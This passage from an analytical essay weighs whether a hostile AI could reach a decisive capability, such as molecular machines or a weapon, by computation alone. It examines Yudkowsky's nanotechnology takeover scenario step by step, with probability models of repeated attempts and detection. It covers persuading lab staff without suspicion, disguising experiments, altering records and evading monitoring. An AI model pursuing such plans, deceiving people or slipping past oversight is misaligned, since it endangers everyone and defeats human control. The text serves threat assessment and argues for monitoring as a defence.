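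Simulations of people become more accurate with more real-world data. Park and colleagues trained a fairly small model on some participants' interviews and survey answers, and it correctly predicted 75.2 per cent of other participants' answers to the same questions. When they trained it on demographic facts instead, it predicted 62.2 per cent correctly. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In completely new studies, their best model's predictions were 36 per cent closer to the real pattern of answers. Training on some of a study's conditions improved predictions for its other conditions by 71 per cent, so data from the situation being predicted helped more than data about people in general.

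Simulations can probably improve further, because a model's accuracy could in principle exceed the 79.5 per cent agreement between people's first and second answers. If someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88 per cent of the time, their answers on two occasions will agree only 79 per cent of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), but a model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 88 per cent of the time. A company or government with years of someone's private messages might get closer to that figure than a researcher with a two-hour interview. Leaders who expect hostile surveillance will try to keep such records from rivals, and may plant false ones.

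An AI that talks to its target can also collect missing information during the conversation. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted four-fifths of each interview, the simulations still got 67.1 per cent of the survey answers right, which preserved about three-quarters of the gain from using the full interview. Even a short conversation could therefore reveal a good deal about someone's opinions. The AI can also notice that an argument has failed and try another, so it needs a much less accurate forecast of the target's reactions than someone who has to write the whole script in advance.

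The economic games suggest that conversation is less useful for predicting how someone will bargain. The simulations' choices correlated with the participants' choices at between 0.45 and 0.57, and the simulations with the most information about a person did no better than the others. People's own choices two weeks earlier correlated at 0.90, so how someone had played predicted their choices far better than two hours of hearing them talk about themselves. A planner may likewise have to bargain with a rival government to learn how it bargains, and the rival will learn about the planner at the same time.

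## Scenario analysis and expert judgement on decisive capability

Nobody has observed an AI trying to reach a decisive capability through computation, so the arguments that address the question directly rest on judgement. The people making them know a lot about parts of the problem, but they have no record of scored forecasts about anything similar, and some of them work for companies that sell AI. Their estimates are weaker evidence than a blind test in chemistry, but their reasoning is still useful because it shows which assumptions matter most.

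### The scenario in five steps

The computational physicist who answered Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario divided it into five steps. The AI has to:

1. persuade people to do the laboratory work without making them suspicious
2. design proteins that assemble into a tiny working factory
3. get that factory to build a more capable one
4. use the better factory to make a weapon
5. deploy the weapon so that it works almost everywhere at once

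For each step, the physicist asked whether the AI could succeed within a few tries and with almost no experiments. Persuasion looked easy because AI can already pass for a person in a short exchange, although someone in the laboratory might still become suspicious. Designing the protein factory looked unlikely to work because the AI would have to predict how the parts interact with their surroundings, including electrical properties as hard to calculate as band gaps. Mistakes in building the better factory would do little harm, so the AI could try again. The physicist thought the weapon and its worldwide use probably couldn't be computed, because people and environments vary too much.

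The physicist estimated a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one step can't be computed in practice, but called the judgements about individual steps guesses. Some of those judgements concern subjects outside computational physics.

The figure depends on how the steps are related. The physicist more or less conceded persuasion and the better factory, which leaves three steps. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of being computable, the chance that all three are is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, in line with the estimate. But an AI that could design a molecular factory without experiments would be exceptionally good at simulation, so it would also be more likely to succeed at the weapon step. If success at one step guaranteed success at the others, the combined chance would be 20 per cent.

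The scenario also requires the weapon to kill nearly everyone at the same moment. Coercing rivals might require much less.

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the scenario with electronics. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have already studied every chip on it in isolation. No comparable catalogue of tested parts exists for molecular machines. The essay also points out that an AI depends on people for electricity and computer chips. If a weapon killed those people, the AI could not survive unless it already had machines to replace them.

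Yudkowsky replied that the same style of argument would have led people in 2008 to say that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold. Some people did tell him that, and AlphaFold 2 proved them wrong. He had expected a superintelligence to predict the folding only of proteins chosen for being easy, so progress went further than he had forecast.

This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that something can't be computed. It gives less support to the idea of designing without data, because AlphaFold learned from a large archive of measured structures, and no such archive exists for molecular factories. The head of a molecular nanotechnology company, commenting on the dispute, wrote that the chemistry software of the time didn't come close to the precision needed for work on such machines. Software has improved since then, but the claim came from someone who had tried.

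### What extra attempts are worth

Suppose that each of the five steps has a 50 per cent chance of working and that the chances are independent. The whole plan then succeeds about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). If the planner can make up to k attempts at each of n steps, and each attempt works with probability p, the chance of success is

P = [1 − (1 − p)^k]^n

With three attempts at each step, a step succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time and the whole plan 51 per cent of the time. To do as well with one attempt per step, a planner would need simulations good enough to raise every step's success rate from 50 to 87.5 per cent. Raising it to 60 per cent brings the plan's success rate only to 8 per cent, and raising it to 70 per cent brings the plan to 17 per cent. Allowing a second attempt at each step, with no improvement in simulation, brings the plan to 24 per cent. Feedback from the world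 can therefore improve the plan's chances more than a moderately better simulator.

This calculation assumes that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one more likely to fail. That is reasonable if 50 per cent means that half of the candidate designs work. If 50 per cent means that the planner doesn't know whether the step is possible, trying again doesn't raise the plan's chance of success above 3 per cent. Most real problems fall in between, and a planner who learns why an attempt failed may do better the next time.

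Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) reports that two Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded against 14, although only 22 to 35 per cent of the individual designs bound. This hit rate is far higher than those in the CACHE contests, but the contests asked for small molecules, which is a different task.

At those rates, someone who could make only one design for each of five targets would have a 0.05 to 0.5 per cent chance of getting binders for all five. With ten designs for each target, the chance would be 65 to 93 per cent. The real figures would differ, because failures tend to cluster on difficult targets. Fifty laboratory tests aren't many, so this is good evidence that computation can greatly reduce the number of experiments. But without any tests, nobody would know which of the fifty designs had worked.

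### Other plans and better experiments

Ruling out one plan doesn't rule out the rest. A reader of the physicist's argument compared it to a proof that a cipher is secure. Attackers can sometimes break such a cipher by timing the computer that runs it. On this view, a smarter opponent will find something the proof left out.

The physicist answered that this reasoning would protect any claim from criticism. Someone could assert that an AI in a sealed computer will kill everyone within a minute and, when shown that the proposed method is impossible, reply that the AI would think of another. The objection is fair, particularly because Yudkowsky had offered the nanotechnology plan as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. But the physicist's case doesn't establish that every plan is impossible. The physicist thinks no computable plan would guarantee success, but that one with a very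 small chance of working might exist.

Yudkowsky and Soares no longer base their argument on this technology. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that the book's takeover scenario does not use it. They also argue that an engineer needs only one approach to work, even if a thousand others fail.

If each plan has an independent 3 per cent chance of working, an AI would have to try about 22 for an even chance that at least one succeeds. Inventors of aircraft could fail that often in public and carry on, but an AI that had failed at one takeover would find the next much harder. It could compare thousands of plans by computation and attempt only the best, but that plan would probably be worse than it looked, because choosing the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to select an overestimate (the optimizer's curse).

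Yudkowsky and Soares's main reply concerns the quality of experiments. They contrast software with space probes. Programmers try things constantly because they lose almost nothing when a trial fails. Engineers who build a probe get one launch, so they design it much more carefully and pack in instruments that they can redirect from Earth to investigate new questions. An AI that found thinking much easier than experimenting would presumably work the same way.

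Space probes are a good example of getting something right on the first real attempt, but they are also among the most heavily tested machines people build. Engineers can shake, freeze and heat the parts on the ground because they know roughly what conditions the probe will meet and have decades of data from earlier missions.

Existing data may also contain answers that no one has noticed. Chemistry World's *Could AI research assistants speed up scientific discovery?* describes systems from Google DeepMind and the research laboratory FutureHouse that look for approved drugs that might treat other diseases. This is a favourable case because people have already tested the drugs' safety and only need to find out whether they work for the new purpose, but that still takes an experiment.

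### Delay, mistakes and detection

The physicist accepts that an AI could run experiments, or have people run them, but argues that experiments take time, can involve mistakes the AI can't undo, and leave signs that someone might notice.

The five-step example can include this risk by giving each attempt, whether or not it works, some chance of alerting people who then stop the plan. The table gives the chance that the AI completes all five steps undetected if each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success.

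| Chance of detection at each attempt | One attempt per step | Up to three attempts per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% |
| 5% | 2% | 34% |
| 20% | 1% | 9% |

Extra attempts help in every row, so the AI has reason to experiment despite the risk of detection. But good monitoring reduces the plan's chance of success from about a half to less than a tenth. The physicist therefore suggests that watching for unexplained experiments could be one of the more valuable ways to prevent a takeover, especially if other AI systems do the watching.

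*Making Nanobots* argues that an AI couldn't get the data it needs by disguising its experiments as ordinary research, because most of what it needs to learn would be specific to molecular machines and unrelated experiments wouldn't provide it. The essay concludes that people who wanted to delay such machines could probably do so by years with a little cooperation from the rest of the world.

These arguments assume that the AI is working against the people around it. If a government had asked for the weapon, its own laboratories would run the tests and nobody inside would raise the alarm. Rival states would then have to detect the work themselves, and the delay would matter mainly because it gave them time to prepare a defence or build the same weapon.

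### How far intelligence can speed up research

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names five things that limit a very capable AI once intelligence is plentiful. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and many experiments must be done in sequence. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have more ideas than accelerators can test. Some systems are chaotic, some actions would break laws or harm people, and physical laws set absolute limits.

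Amodei expects AI to get round many of these limits gradually, for example by inventing a laboratory method that replaces tests on animals. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That would be extraordinarily fast, but it would still take years of laboratory work. He was writing about medicine and an AI that respects the law. A hostile AI or a state building a weapon might ignore the law, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

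*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, makes a more quantitative case for rapid progress. Its simple model accounts for research getting harder as a field advances and for the diminishing returns from adding researchers. In this model, a century of technological progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. Under the paper's conservative assumptions, once AI matches human researchers, AI research effort grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

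The paper then raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment, which still leaves a very large surplus. This allowance is the weakest part of the calculation because it assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If a project needs ten year-long experiments in sequence, ten million times as much thinking won't finish it in less than ten years unless it shows how to shorten or skip some of them.

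Forethought's paper gives several reasons to expect that AI could do so. Researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. They could reuse old data and, in some fields, replace experiments with simulations. The protein-design results fit this argument well, but the record of the National Ignition Facility (NIF) fits less well. Simulations wrongly predicted ignition there in the 2009–2012 campaign, and scientists needed another ten years of experiments to achieve it.

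The paper also argues that slow fields don't prevent fast progress overall, since a century's worth of advances could come mostly from mathematics, computer science and other areas that need few experiments. This is true of overall progress, but a decisive weapon is one particular technology. Faster mathematics would do little for a weapon that depends on an untested material, but it could greatly help an attack on software or encryption, where AI has already found serious weaknesses without physical experiments.

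### What scientists report

AI is already speeding up research, so scientists can say where work now gets stuck. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), 41 per cent of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week by using AI.

Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Scientific American), adds that about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Among those who save time with AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. The survey covered 637 scientists recruited through online panels, so it may include too many frequent users of AI.

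Discovery can speed up even as the queue of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and one of them usually works. If AI doubles the number of ideas to 20, the backlog grows by ten a month and the laboratory makes no extra discoveries. But if AI also helps to pick the best ten, and three of them work, discoveries triple without any more experiments. The backlog grows equally in both cases, so the survey's figure on backlogs doesn't show which is happening. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders and policymakers.

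Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, nonetheless found that 98 per cent of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) explains, the 250 respondents answered a question about an imagined discovery, so the result measures expectations rather than progress. All of them already used ChatGPT, or had at least signed up for a plan that offers it.

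Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions and estimates what would happen if AI did all the non-physical work in a project. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the same research budget would produce up to 15 or 16 times as much in computing, mathematics and statistics, and three to four times as much in biology, chemistry and materials science, because researchers in those three fields spend about 40 per cent of their time on physical work.

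If most scientists adopt current AI, the estimated output is 1.96 times as high in computing and 1.41 times as high in chemistry. These figures come from an economic model that doesn't fully include the cost of equipment and materials or the quality of the ideas, so they shouldn't count as observed gains. But the gap between fields is what one would expect if experiments were the main constraint.

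### Automated laboratories

Anthropic's lower estimate for laboratory sciences assumes people still do the physical work. Robots could do some of it, work through the night and pass each result straight to the AI that chooses the next test. An automated laboratory speeds up experiments and can run many at once, but it still gets its data from the real system.

James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that the range of experiments robots can handle is "still fairly limited", mostly to some kinds of chemistry. Animal experiments are much harder to automate. Existing automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive, and robots that handle real materials create safety problems that software doesn't have.

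Better robots would weaken some of the arguments against a rapid takeover. *Making Nanobots* says its conclusion would need to be reconsidered if factories could make new kinds of machine without major retooling, or if robots could run laboratories without people. Fewer technicians would then be present to notice something odd, but the laboratory's owner would still have a record of what the robots had done, provided the AI couldn't alter it, and someone would still have to supply the materials.

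Automation also can't shorten every wait. A robot can start a thousand cell cultures in the time a technician takes to start ten, but the cells grow no faster. Parallel tests help when the designer can list the candidates in advance, as with the fifty proteins, but much less when one result determines what to try next, as it often did at NIF.

### Estimating one technology at a time

People on both sides of the dispute mostly argue about what a superintelligence could do in general. In July 2026, Epoch AI proposed that researchers instead estimate what one specific technology would require from an AI with stated abilities. The assumptions about the AI might cover the number of AI workers, their speed and the equipment they control. Epoch wrote that "almost nobody's thinking about it right now".

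In the one public example Epoch could name, Damon Binder found that a simple solar power system built by robots could double in size within weeks. Solar panels are a favourable case because people already make them in huge numbers. An estimate for molecular machinery would have to include the research needed to build it for the first time.

A very simple version of such an estimate is

time = number of rounds × (thinking time ÷ speed-up + experiment time)

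Suppose a technology takes human researchers 30 rounds of work, each with four weeks of thinking and two weeks of experiments. That comes to 180 weeks, or about three and a half years. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would need 61 weeks. If better simulation cut the number of rounds to ten, the time would fall to about 20 weeks, and robots that halved the length of each experiment would bring it down to about ten. Making the AI another 100 times as fast would then save less than three days.

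The numbers are invented, but they suggest that researchers should try to measure how many rounds remain and how long each one takes, since the answer depends mostly on these once thinking is fast. Blind tests and laboratory records can provide evidence on both.

One objection to Epoch's proposal is that nobody can model a mind much better than their own. Epoch replies that researchers could start by considering a billion AIs that match the best human experts. If those AIs could build a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, the remaining disagreement would be about which extra abilities would make the difference. Epoch also cites successful predictions of technology, such as Arthur C. Clarke's description of communications satellites about 19 years early, but admits that it selected for successes.

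For weapons, publishing a detailed account of the quickest route would help anyone who wanted to follow it. Researchers could keep the technical reasoning private and publish only the expected number of rounds, the time and the facilities required, which is most of what a government needs for planning. This would make the estimate harder for outsiders to check.
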